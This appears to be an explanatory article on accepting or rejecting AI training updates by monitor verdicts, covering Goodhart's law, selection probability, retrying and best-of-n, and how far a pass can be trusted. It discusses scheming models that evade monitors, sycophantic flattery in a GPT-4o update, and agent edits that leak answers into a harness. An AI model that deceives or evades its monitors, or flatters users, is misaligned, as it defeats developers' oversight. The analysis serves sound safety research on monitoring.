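# How accepting or rejecting training updates optimises a model against the monitor that judges them

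## What it means to gate a training update

To gate a training update is to adopt it only if the updated model passes a test. Developers change an AI model many times over its working life. They fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples), alter the rewards it trains on, or rewrite the instructions and tools it is given. Any of these changes can make the model worse in unintended ways, so many developers gate them.

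The most important tests look for misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that the developers did not want, and drift, meaning gradual change in a model's behaviour over many updates. Nobody can observe either directly, so the tests rely on indirect evidence and are sometimes wrong. If a developer repeatedly rejects updates that fail a test, the resulting model will be partly shaped by that test, including its mistakes. Researchers disagree about how concerning this is.

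### One pass through the loop

Each pass begins when a proposer makes a candidate update. The proposer may be a training run, a team of engineers or an AI agent, and the update may be a new set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a new set of instructions. A monitor then scores the candidate. The monitor might be a batch of test questions, a second model that reads transcripts, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activity. The gate is the rule that uses this score to accept or reject the candidate. An accepted candidate replaces the incumbent, which is the current version; otherwise the incumbent stays.

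Some gates are very formal. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes that developers write the gate before they build the feature it protects, as code that returns pass or fail, and rerun all the earlier gates on every change. Other gates allow people to meet and use their judgement.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple mathematical model that fits gating well. Someone cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and permits only states of the world where M is at least some threshold c. For a training update, G is the candidate's true quality, M is its score, and the difference M − G is the monitor error. Suppose the threshold is 70. A candidate whose true quality is 60 should fail, but an error of +12 raises its score to 72, so the gate accepts a bad update, which is called a false pass.

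Some monitor error is due to chance. *Masked Erosion* (2026) analyses a "greedy" gate, which accepts an edit to an AI agent whenever the edited agent outscores the current one on a batch of tasks. An edit that changes nothing passes with probability (1 − π)/2, where π is the chance of a tie. If ties happen one time in five, it passes 40% of the time.

The remaining errors come from what the tests don't measure, so adding more questions of the same sort will not fix them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a false pass of this kind. In April 2025, a candidate update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it launched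 the update. It began rolling the update back within days because the new version flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination.

A stricter gate rejects more good updates as well as more bad ones. The pass rate, the share of candidates that the gate accepts, can vary widely for the same set of updates. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey about robots, describes a simulation by Ma and Wu in which a cautious statistical gate accepted none of a fixed stream of updates, while a less cautious one accepted 31.6% of them. In separate runs where the robot kept learning from the updates it had adopted, accepting every update worked better than either gate. The survey also reports that gating helped when Wei and colleagues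 let an AI agent revise the software around a robot's model. Accepting every revision made the robot perform worse within a few rounds, while accepting only revisions that beat the best version so far raised success on held-out tasks from 51% to 67%. Whether a gate does more good than harm therefore depends a good deal on the kind of updates the proposer tends to produce.

### Retrying, keeping the best and chaining

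Developers can use the same monitor in three ways, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

Developers can retry until a model passes. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, most of them bad. The developer trains a model with one idea, tests it after training, discards it if it fails, and starts afresh with another idea. The resulting model is a random draw from those that pass.

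They can also generate n candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n. This method has no fixed threshold, so whether a candidate is kept depends on the other candidates' scores. An error that raises a candidate's score makes it more likely to be kept, so the kept candidate tends to be worse than its score suggests (the winner's curse).

They can instead chain accepted updates, so that each one becomes the starting point for the next. If a bad update passes, later candidates inherit it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as an example, since each generation descends from the survivors of the last.

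Developers can end up retrying without intending to. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* discusses a system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) that describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to steer the training. nostalgebraist infers an unstated stopping rule, which is to continue until a snapshot passes enough of the tests and then release it. This procedure guarantees a model that passes most of the tests, but it is less clear how much passing then tells anyone about the model's alignment.

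### No gradient through the monitor

The obvious alternative to a gate is to train the model to satisfy the monitor. Training works by reducing a number, the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. The gradient gives, for every weight in the model, the direction of change that would reduce the loss fastest, and training moves the weights a little that way, over and over. To bring a monitor in, a developer adds its score as a penalty. In the notation of Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the loss becomes

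L(θ) = R(θ) + λ·ω(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, R for the ordinary task loss, ω for the monitor's penalty and λ for how heavily that penalty counts.

If the monitor reads the model's internal activity, the gradient of ω has two parts. The first makes badly scored outputs less likely. The second runs back through the monitor's score and adjusts the model's internals so that the same output would score better. Engineers can remove the second part by "detaching" the score, which means treating it as a fixed number when they compute the gradient. Strictly, "no gradient through the monitor" requires only this. But a detached score still affects the weight changes through the first part, and Fel and colleagues warn that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, whether or not the score is detached.

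Gating goes further than detaching. Training computes the weight changes from R alone, and the monitor's verdict then determines only whether they are kept or discarded.

The monitor sends no signal to the model and doesn't alter its weights, yet a developer who uses a different monitor may end up keeping a different model. In MacDermott's example, one training idea in ten yields an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. A developer who retries until a model passes therefore has an even chance of getting an aligned one, up from one in ten.

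MacDermott takes this as good news, and it is when compared with adding a penalty to the loss. In the example, every misaligned model that fails the test is very close, in its weights, to one that passes, so a penalty would probably just move failing models enough to pass and leave the chance of alignment at about 10%. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) argues that when developers let a monitor's findings guide their choice of training methods, or patch the problems it finds, they favour the kinds of misalignment it misses, even if they never train on its output. The two arguments are compatible, because filtering raises the share of good models, but the bad ones that remain, like the other 9 survivors in the example, are the ones the test cannot catch.

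Real development also differs from drawing ideas from a list. MacDermott concedes that people normally use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, which gives the proposer information about the monitor even without a gradient. In its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train directly against its alignment audits or its monitors of training and deployment, but that their findings inform training indirectly. It warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation, using interventions with many adjustable parts, could overfit much as direct training would. Its remedy is to test fixes on a small separate test that recreates the problem, and to keep the audits and monitors out of that process.

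### Goodhart's law

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern with the later, better-known wording that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The 2018 paper also retells the story of colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty on rat tails, and the catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

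Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four kinds, which Garrabrant had earlier illustrated in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy* using height as a proxy for basketball skill. In the regressional kind, choosing a high score also means choosing a high error, so a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is much shorter. The extremal kind appears when scores leave the range where the measure used to work. The tallest man on record, for example, needed leg braces to walk. The causal kind comes from raising the score in a way that doesn't affect the quality it stands for. Garrabrant's example is someone who takes up basketball in the hope of growing taller. In the adversarial kind, somebody with other aims learns what the measure is and games it, as an aspiring player might by lying about his height.

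A gate is more vulnerable to some kinds of Goodhart's law than others. The regressional and extremal kinds can already occur in Manheim and Garrabrant's threshold model. Garrabrant points out that the causal kind disappears when one only picks among existing options and does nothing to raise their scores, which describes a gate that never gives the proposer feedback. The adversarial kind requires a party that knows something about the measure. An ordinary training run on the task loss doesn't meet this condition, but an AI agent that receives a written reason for each rejection partly does.

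### Three gates from 2026

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks weight changes for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The monitor judges checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model partway through fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, it runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and measures how far the model's internal activity has moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. It uses these measurements to predict what share of the model's answers would be misaligned, and flags the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%. On 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning datasets not used in calibration, it missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones (1.8%) and raised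 false alarms on 5 of the other 251 (2.0%).

A flag triggers a slower and more expensive test of the model's actual behaviour but does not reject anything, so the system is a monitor and not yet a gate. The same type of predictor missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for which nobody had calibrated it, and recalibration reduced the misses to 16.4%. The 1.8% figure also comes from checkpoints that nobody had selected for passing, so it does not describe what would happen if a developer reran the fine-tuning until no flag appeared.

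*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that edits an agent's harness, which is the prompts, skills, tools and code around a language model. One AI agent studies failed tasks and proposes edits, and another inspects them. This quality gate checks for leakage, meaning edits that write the answers to failed questions into the harness, and for bloat, meaning too many new worked examples. An edit that fails goes back to the proposer with an explanation, and the system abandons it after three unsuccessful revisions. Removing the quality gate lowered final accuracy on one of the paper's benchmarks from 86.9% to 80.1%, so the accuracy checks alone evidently let shortcuts through.

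Those checks begin with a performance gate, which compares the edited agent with the incumbent on the current batch of 40 tasks and on up to two recent batches. In the reported runs the required margin of improvement was zero, so by the published formula a tie on the current batch is enough, and the 2.5% tolerance lets a candidate lose one task on each earlier batch. An accepted edit takes effect immediately, and at the end of each round the system keeps the accepted version that did best on a validation set. HarnessEvolve therefore combines retrying, chaining and best-of-n selection. Because each edit is meant to fix failures on the current batch, and the validation set is used to choose among accepted versions, only the final test set gives a held-out score.

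*AutoRefine* (2026) is more conservative. It turns records of an agent's past work into rules, skills and helper agents, and holds each new item in a staging area. Once a check shows that the item works as described, a replay gate runs the old and new collections on the same cases. The gate accepts the item only if the new collection does better on the cases the item should correct and no worse on any case the old one handled. Passing the gate doesn't guarantee the same results on other cases.

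HarnessEvolve does not change the weights of its language model, and AutoRefine's candidates are also additions around a model. Much of the experimental evidence about gating likewise concerns edits to an agent's instructions, which are easy to produce and test in quantity, whereas a weight update needs a training run. The filtering works the same way in both cases, since a gate acts on scores. The candidates that reach the gate may well differ, though, because an agent that rewrites instructions can read why its last attempt failed and write the next one accordingly, which fine-tuning on a task loss cannot do. The rate of false passes in these experiments is therefore an uncertain guide to the rate for weight updates.

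## Theory: how a pass-or-fail filter moves training without a gradient

A gate affects only which candidates survive, and elementary probability describes that effect exactly.

### What rejection does to the mix of updates

Let p(u) be the probability density with which the proposer produces an update u, and let a(u) be the chance that the gate accepts it. The pass rate Z is the average of a(u) over everything the proposer might produce. By Bayes' rule, the accepted updates have density

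q(u) = p(u) · a(u) / Z

If Z is the overall pass rate, an update that always passes is 1/Z times as common among the survivors as among the proposals, and no update's share can grow by a larger factor. With a pass rate of 10%, a flaw found in one proposal in a thousand can appear in at most one survivor in a hundred.

The KL divergence from proposals to survivors is the average, over survivors, of ln(q(u)/p(u)). If the gate is deterministic, meaning the same update always gets the same verdict, this ratio is 1/Z for every survivor and the divergence is ln(1/Z), which is 0.11 nats at a pass rate of 90%, 2.30 nats at 10% and 4.61 nats at 1%. Keeping the best of n candidates moves the distribution by somewhat less than ln n nats. A gate that never rejects anything has Z = 1 and exerts no selection, however good its monitor is. If chance affects the verdicts, the divergence is smaller than ln(1/Z).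 A gate that decided by coin toss, for example, would reject half the candidates but leave the distribution of updates unchanged.

The divergence measures how strongly the gate selected, but not what it selected for. In MacDermott's example from the previous section, 18 models in 100 pass, which is 1.71 nats of selection if the test is deterministic. Raising the aligned share from 10% to 50% accounts for only 0.51 nats of this. Another 0.05 nats went into choosing among the aligned models, nearly all of which pass. Even in this fairly favourable example, the remaining 1.15 nats, about two thirds of the total, went into selecting the one in ten misaligned models that the test misses.

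It follows that, for any property f of an update, the average of f among survivors equals its average among proposals plus Cov(f, a)/Z, the covariance between the property and acceptance divided by the pass rate. Average true quality rises if better updates are more likely to pass. Any other property that is positively correlated with passing also rises, whether or not the developer wanted it to.

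### The pull on an accepted step

Suppose the proposer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of a model's d weights, so the step u comes from N(0, s²I). This noise is isotropic (it has no preferred direction). Suppose also that the steps are small enough for the monitor's score to change linearly, by g·u, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. Nobody computes g, and the gate accepts a step if the score goes up.

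The step's component along g is Gaussian with mean zero. The gate accepts only steps where this component is positive, so its mean among accepted steps is s√(2/π), or about 0.80s. The other d − 1 components don't affect the score, so the gate doesn't change their distribution and their mean stays zero. The mean accepted step is therefore about 0.80s in the direction of the monitor's gradient.

Other thresholds work the same way. A stricter gate pulls harder, though the gain from extra strictness shrinks:

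| Pass rate | KL divergence (nats) | Mean accepted step along the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.19s |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.80s |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.75s |
| 1% | 4.61 | 2.67s |

A single accepted step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Its length is about s√d, but very little of that lies along the gradient, so the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is typically about √(2/(πd)). With d = 10,000 weights, the cosine is about 0.008, an angle of roughly 89.5 degrees.

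If the gradient keeps its direction, the aligned parts of T accepted steps add up to 0.80sT, while the random parts partly cancel and grow only as s√(dT). The aligned total catches up with the random one at T = πd/2, which is about 15,700 accepted steps for a model with 10,000 weights and about 11 billion for one with seven billion.

Each accepted step raises the monitor's score by 0.80s|g| on average, however many weights the model has, so the effect isn't negligible in a large model. Ten accepted steps raise the score by about 8s|g|, whereas ten ungated steps would typically move it by about 3s|g|, up or down. The score can therefore improve steadily while the weights seem to wander at random.

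The monitor's error determines how much of that improvement is real, because the gradient of the score is the sum of the gradients of true quality and of error. Suppose these two gradients are at right angles, with quality rising at 4 points per unit of distance along its own gradient and error at 3. The score then rises at 5 points per unit along the combined direction, and an average accepted step adds about 2.6s to quality and 1.4s to error. About 36% of the apparent progress is error, and a stricter threshold does not change that proportion while the linear approximation holds. Quality still rises in this example, and would fall only if the direction that improves the score lowered quality.

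Random errors in the monitor weaken the filter's effect. If each test adds fresh noise as large as the typical real change in score, the mean accepted step drops from 0.80s to 0.56s. More noise lowers it further, but never to zero.

### From one step to a whole training run

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this for entire training runs. Each round of the procedure adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight of a neural network and computes the resulting change ΔU in the loss. It keeps the new weights with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)) and otherwise restores the old ones. A larger β makes the rule stricter. When β is infinite, the procedure accepts a change only if the loss does not increase, which makes it a gate that compares each candidate with the incumbent.

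The proof writes down how the probability of each possible set of weights changes from round to round, then expands the result for small σ. With infinite β, the weights x follow

dx/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) · ∇U/|∇U| + random noise

where t counts proposals. The factor 1/√(2π) is about 0.40, half of the 0.80 found above, because half of the proposals fail and leave the weights where they were. Dividing the gradient by its own length means that the speed doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. A bare pass or fail reveals which way the score improves but very little about how fast. With finite β, the gate sometimes accepts a worse candidate, and the drift becomes −(βσ²/2)∇U, which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In both cases the noise cancels when one averages over many independent runs, and the average path is the one that gradient descent would take. For a gate on training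 updates, U is the monitor's score with its sign reversed.

The theorem assumes that the loss is a fixed function of the weights, so it doesn't cover a monitor that gives different scores to the same model. It also assumes Gaussian mutations small enough for the higher-order terms to be negligible. It doesn't require a particular architecture or a population of competing networks.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on small networks. They trained one with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave, accepting only changes that did not increase the loss, and compared the average of 1,000 such runs with gradient descent. The weights agreed closely, though the largest ones differed somewhat. They repeated the test on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, and the average of 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. With β set to 1,000, individual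 runs did not look much like gradient descent, but their average still followed it. Larger mutations made the match worse. Moderately large mutations can still train a network, but along a different path, and very large ones hardly train it at all.

A developer has one model, not the average of a thousand, so the noise matters in practice. This procedure also needs about πd proposals, each tested separately and half of them rejected, before the aligned part of the movement equals the random part. Differentiating through a monitor gives the direction for every weight in a single pass. Gating can therefore push the model in the same direction as training on the monitor, but far less efficiently, and a good part of the case for filtering depends on that difference.

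### When the proposer learns what passes

So far, the proposer has kept making the same kind of random change. But real proposers often learn from the verdicts, for instance when engineers train an AI agent on its own accepted edits.

Let φ stand for the proposer's adjustable settings, so that it produces updates with density p_φ(u) and pass rate Z(φ). Differentiating the logarithm of the pass rate gives

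∇ ln Z(φ) = the average of ∇ ln p_φ(u) over accepted updates

The right-hand side is the direction in which ordinary training would adjust the proposer to make the accepted updates more likely. So a developer who refits the proposer to its own accepted updates is doing gradient ascent on the log pass rate. The calculation uses only the monitor's verdicts, so the monitor can be a black box or a committee.

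*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this identity for language models whose answers a checker marks right or wrong. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) connects it with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. The first step of refitting points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In this sense the verdicts act as a reward, and the signal is like the part of a monitor penalty that remains when engineers detach the score. Further steps on the same batch of accepted updates move the proposer towards the survivors' distribution q instead.

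Suppose a proposer uses two training recipes equally often, and the gate passes 30% of the updates from the first and 10% from the second. The overall pass rate is 20%, and three quarters of the accepted updates come from the first recipe. A proposer refitted to those updates uses the first recipe three quarters of the time, and 25% of its updates pass. After five rounds of refitting, it uses the first recipe more than 99% of the time.

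The proposer changes faster when its choices have a larger effect on its chance of passing. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a round of refitting raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. Russo also proves that exact refitting never lowers the success rate, which is reassuring if success means what the developer intended. But if one recipe passes more often than another because its flaws are harder to detect, the proposer abandons the other as quickly as it would if the first were better.

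*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point formally for language models trained on an automatic checker's verdicts. The average reward equals the total acceptance rate, which includes both correct answers and wrongly accepted ones. Training raises that rate, but it may also raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

A stricter standard for success can make training results worse. Russo considers 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One reliably gives about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but tend to give either very little or nearly 1. Raising the threshold for success favours the reliable option at first, and refitting then improves the true average. But at a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option succeeds about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so refitting favours the volatile options and lowers the true average. Russo's general result is that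 a proxy standard's benefit depends on both how sharply it separates the options and how well it correlates with the real goal.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) analyses a generative model that developers retrain repeatedly on the outputs users picked. The model converges on whatever scores highest with users, and the variation in that score disappears. For a gate, this would mean a pass rate close to 100% and no further selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) adds malicious users who choose by a different standard. If that standard correlates positively with what genuine users want, the model still improves for genuine users. If the correlation is negative, that improvement is no longer guaranteed, and mixing real data into the training is not enough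 to restore the guarantee.

### How real updates differ from random noise

Random changes to a large model's weights can improve its performance. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise to pretrained language models, kept the variants that scored best on a task, and combined their answers by voting. With the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training. The variants that helped most on one task tended to do worse on others. The source of the gains is somewhat uncertain. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) got similar gains from a frozen model by adding random biases to its outputs, and Gan and Isola attribute part of their own gains to better formatting of answers.

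Random changes to a model are much less likely to improve its score once it has trained on that score. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) studied evolution strategies, a method that makes many random variants of a model and moves the model by an average of their changes, weighted towards the higher-scoring variants. With 30 variants per round on models with seven billion weights, a fair number of variants beat their parent early on. Partway through training almost none did, because the score curves downward in so many directions that nearly any random step of that size lowers it. Training through a gate that accepted only improvements would have stopped there. Smaller steps sometimes did beat the parent, but at that scale small jumps in the score hid most of the difference between good and bad directions, and training went much more slowly.

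The parent model nevertheless kept improving under evolution strategies, because the variants that lost least still indicated a good direction. When Dailey and colleagues instead moved the parent a short way towards the best of the 30 variants, it also improved, though more slowly than with averaging. A proposer that sees the scores of rejected candidates can therefore learn much more than one that sees only pass-or-fail verdicts.

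They estimated that each update moved the model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement. The irrelevant movement can be harmful. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model on four tasks in turn, once with evolution strategies and once with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses gradients. The two methods did about equally well on the tasks, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), also found that evolution strategies progressively eroded earlier skills. A chain of gated random changes would carry the same risk for anything its monitor doesn't measure.

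Developers produce most updates by gradient training, and these updates are far more concentrated. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, the GRPO updates were roughly a hundredth as long as the others and left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reduced the change in each weight matrix to a single pattern, scaled up or down, and kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that applying the same shifts to a model's internal activity for every input preserved about 85% of the effect of a common kind of fine-tuning.

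This can make a gate's pull much stronger. If candidates differ in only k independent directions, k replaces d in the earlier formulas. With k = 10, the typical cosine is 0.25 within those directions, and the aligned part overtakes the random part after about 16 accepted steps. *Hyper-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) set up such a search deliberately. It mixed the updates from up to ten short reinforcement learning runs, varying a set of coefficients (960 for the smallest model) and selecting the best mixture on validation accuracy. The result was up to 1% better than ordinary GRPO, with 10% fewer gradient steps. It isn't clear how small k is in normal development, because the studies of concentrated updates looked mainly at how training changes a model, while a gate acts on the differences between candidates.

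Concentration also limits the directions in which a gate can push. When the candidates vary more in some directions than in others, the pull follows Σg instead of g, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the candidate steps. Whitelam and colleagues derive a case of this in which each weight has its own mutation size. A weight that no candidate changes does not move, however large the monitor's gradient is for that weight. In a simplified model of training, *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) shows that the noise from random data batches is largest in the directions where the task loss curves most. If the monitor responds mainly to other directions, candidates that differ only in this noise will get similar scores, and the gate will have little basis for choosing between them.

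Some evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning runs differ in ways a safety monitor would detect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion weights had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A filter that rejected scores above 0.75 would have passed the first run and failed the second, so a developer whose run failed could have got a pass by changing only the seed.

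Finally, training on a task moves the model in a consistent direction, unlike pure noise. If the task loss pushes the monitor's score up, nearly everything passes and the gate adds little. Suppose training lowers the score by one standard deviation on average, as it might if the task rewards behaviour that the monitor penalises. A gate that requires an improvement then passes only 16% of candidates, and the survivors' scores rise by about half a standard deviation. Some survivors will really have drifted less than the other candidates, while others will have drifted just as far in ways the monitor measures poorly. The proportion of each depends on how much of the variation in scores is monitor error.

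## Theory: how far a pass can be trusted after many attempts

A developer whose model has passed, perhaps after a dozen others failed, wants to know how likely that model is to be good. MacDermott's 2025 post gives an answer that does not depend on the number of failures. Most replies to the post are about when that answer holds.

### MacDermott's argument

In MacDermott's example, one idea in ten is good and the test is right 90% of the time, so the odds that a model is good are 1 to 9 before the test. A pass multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, the chance that a good model passes divided by the chance that a bad one does. The ratio here is 90/10, or 9, so the odds become even and a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good.

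The 50% figure for retrying follows arithmetically from the set-up, while the 10% figure for training on the test is MacDermott's guess about what gradient training would do.

To show why the two methods differ, he imagines two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Both test for French by asking for a translation of the same sentence. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate it, and the first to succeed does speak French. Bob puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, so the next passer-by gets the translation from a chatbot. Alice's test stayed as reliable as before because her strangers had no chance to prepare.

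MacDermott argues that a developer who detects misalignment can discard the model and try again, rather than having to either stop developing AI or train against the detector. He concedes that this may not achieve much. If 1% of ideas are good and good models are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a pass raises the odds that a model is good from 1:99 to 2:99, or a chance of about 2%. Even the original test would raise a 1% base rate only to about 8%. He suggests combining several tests. Passing seven of the weaker tests, each doubling the odds, would raise the chance from 1% to more than 50%, provided that the tests' mistakes were independent.

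### What the survivors have in common

In MacDermott's example, 100 of 1,000 candidate models are good and 900 are bad. The test passes 90 of each, so it rejects 810 bad models and 10 good ones. It creates no new hidden failures, because the 90 bad models that pass were in the pool from the start.

But the 90 models that the test misses went from 9% of the candidates to 50% of the survivors. If the test always gives the same result for the same model, rerunning it on the 180 survivors provides no new information, because they will all pass again.

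A different test can still help. If a second test is just as accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, 81 good and 9 bad models remain, so a model that passes both tests is 90% likely to be good. If the second test instead misses half of the bad models that passed the first, 45 bad ones remain and the probability is only 64%.

There are reasons to expect some overlap. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research used to judge whether the next model is safe. Separate pieces of evidence would share assumptions and methods, the agents would share weights and training data, and the human reviewers would share biases. Treating the evidence as independent could make a safety assessment badly overconfident even if every result in it were correct. They also expect agents trained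 for human approval to make mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, which is the survivors' problem with human reviewers as the monitor.

The post *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* sorts models into three types: aligned models, which don't scheme; weak schemers, whose scheming the monitor detects; and strong schemers, which evade the monitor. Scheming means deceptively pursuing aims the developers do not share. In the post's worked example, 60% of models are weak schemers, at least 30% are aligned and at most 10% are strong schemers. If exactly 30% are aligned and 10% are strong schemers, a filter that removes every weak schemer and no other models leaves those two groups in their original ratio of three to one. The aligned share then rises from 30% to 75%, and the strong schemers' share rises from 10% to 25%.

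*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* is mainly about training, but a commenter on the post points out that restarting the run whenever the monitor detects scheming would act as such a filter, as long as each new run is independent of the last.

Whether the rise from 10% to 25% is bad news depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Retrying until a model passes is much safer than releasing the first model untested, which would release a schemer 70% of the time. But it is more dangerous than testing one model and giving up if it fails, which would release a strong schemer only 10% of the time and nothing 60% of the time. Retrying turns that 60% into further releases, a quarter of them strong schemers.

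### When the number of attempts matters

If the candidates are independent draws from a source whose quality is known, a pass on the fiftieth attempt is as strong evidence of a good model as a pass on the first. In MacDermott's example, each attempt passes with probability 18%, so the developer needs between five and six attempts on average, and the model that passes is 50% likely to be good however many attempts it took. But more attempts raise the chance that the developer releases something, and therefore the chance that they release a bad model, which is 9% with one attempt and 43% with up to ten.

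But nobody knows in advance what share of training ideas are good, which changes the answer. A commenter on MacDermott's post objected that the ideas are probably correlated, because alignment may be easy, in which case many of them work, or hard, in which case almost none do. MacDermott agreed, and added that testing matters only when some ideas work and others fail, and that he would expect some to fail even if alignment were easy.

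Suppose half of all possible worlds are easy, with 50% of ideas good, and half are hard, with 1% good. The test is the same as before. In an easy world, half of all candidates pass, and a passing model is 90% likely to be good. In a hard world, about 11% pass, and a passing model is 8% likely to be good. Because candidates fail more often in hard worlds, each failure is evidence that the developer is in one.

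| Failures before the first pass | Chance of an easy world, judged from the failures | Chance that the passing model is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 36% | 67% |
| 3 | 15% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.5% | 10% |

The earlier failures have not made the tenth model any worse. They have shown the developer what sort of source it came from.

Outsiders therefore need to know the number of attempts. A developer who always continues until something passes will get a passing model in either kind of world, so hearing that a model passed doesn't help to tell the two apart. Someone who hears only that the model passed should put the chance that it is good at 49%, well below the 75% that a pass on a single permitted attempt would justify.

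Uncertainty about the test can instead make a pass more trustworthy after repeated failures. Suppose the base rate is known to be 10%, but the test is equally likely to be the usual one or a lax one that passes half of all bad models. If a model passes on the first try, it is only 25% likely to be good, because the test may well be lax. After nine failures, the test is almost certainly the strict one, and a model that then passes is 49% likely to be good. A long run of failures therefore suggests both that the developer's ideas are poor and that the test is strict. The developer needs some independent evidence on both, for instance from running the test on models deliberately made misaligned.

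Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan that would depend heavily on retrying. Developers would audit a model at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods in parallel. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the training, change it and repeat the process until no warning signs appeared. If the model kept failing in consistent ways, they would change plans, which is also the recommendation in the table.

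The essay says that each round applies some selection pressure against the tests. It says developers could plausibly run thousands of rounds without much harm if they had excellent versions of all the tests it lists, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three tests. These are judgements made without a calculation, but a simple calculation agrees with them. If each test misses 10% of bad models and the mistakes are independent, one bad model in a million passes six tests, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 bad models does so is about 0.1%. One in a hundred passes two tests, and the chance that at least one of ten does so is nearly 10%. If the tests tend to miss the same models, both chances are higher, and the figure for six tests could be too low by orders of magnitude. A note adds that the more rounds developers need, the more they should want new tests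 that they can introduce late in the process.

### Retesting the same candidate

The analysis so far assumes that the test always gives the same result for the same model. Many monitors can give different results because they use a random sample of questions or a second model whose judgements vary. A developer can then retest a failed candidate without changing it and hope for a better result.

Suppose a bad model has a 10% chance of passing each run of the test and a good model has a 90% chance, with each run independent. Over ten runs, the bad model has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least once, and the good model is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 for a single run to about 1.5. If 10% of candidates are good, a model that passes at least once is then only about 15% likely to be good. Retesting is therefore much worse than drawing new candidates, which would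 have kept the figure at 50%.

Repeated runs are useful if the developer counts all of them. Requiring two passes out of two gives a likelihood ratio of 81, and a model that passes both is 90% likely to be good. Repeating runs this way averages out only chance errors.

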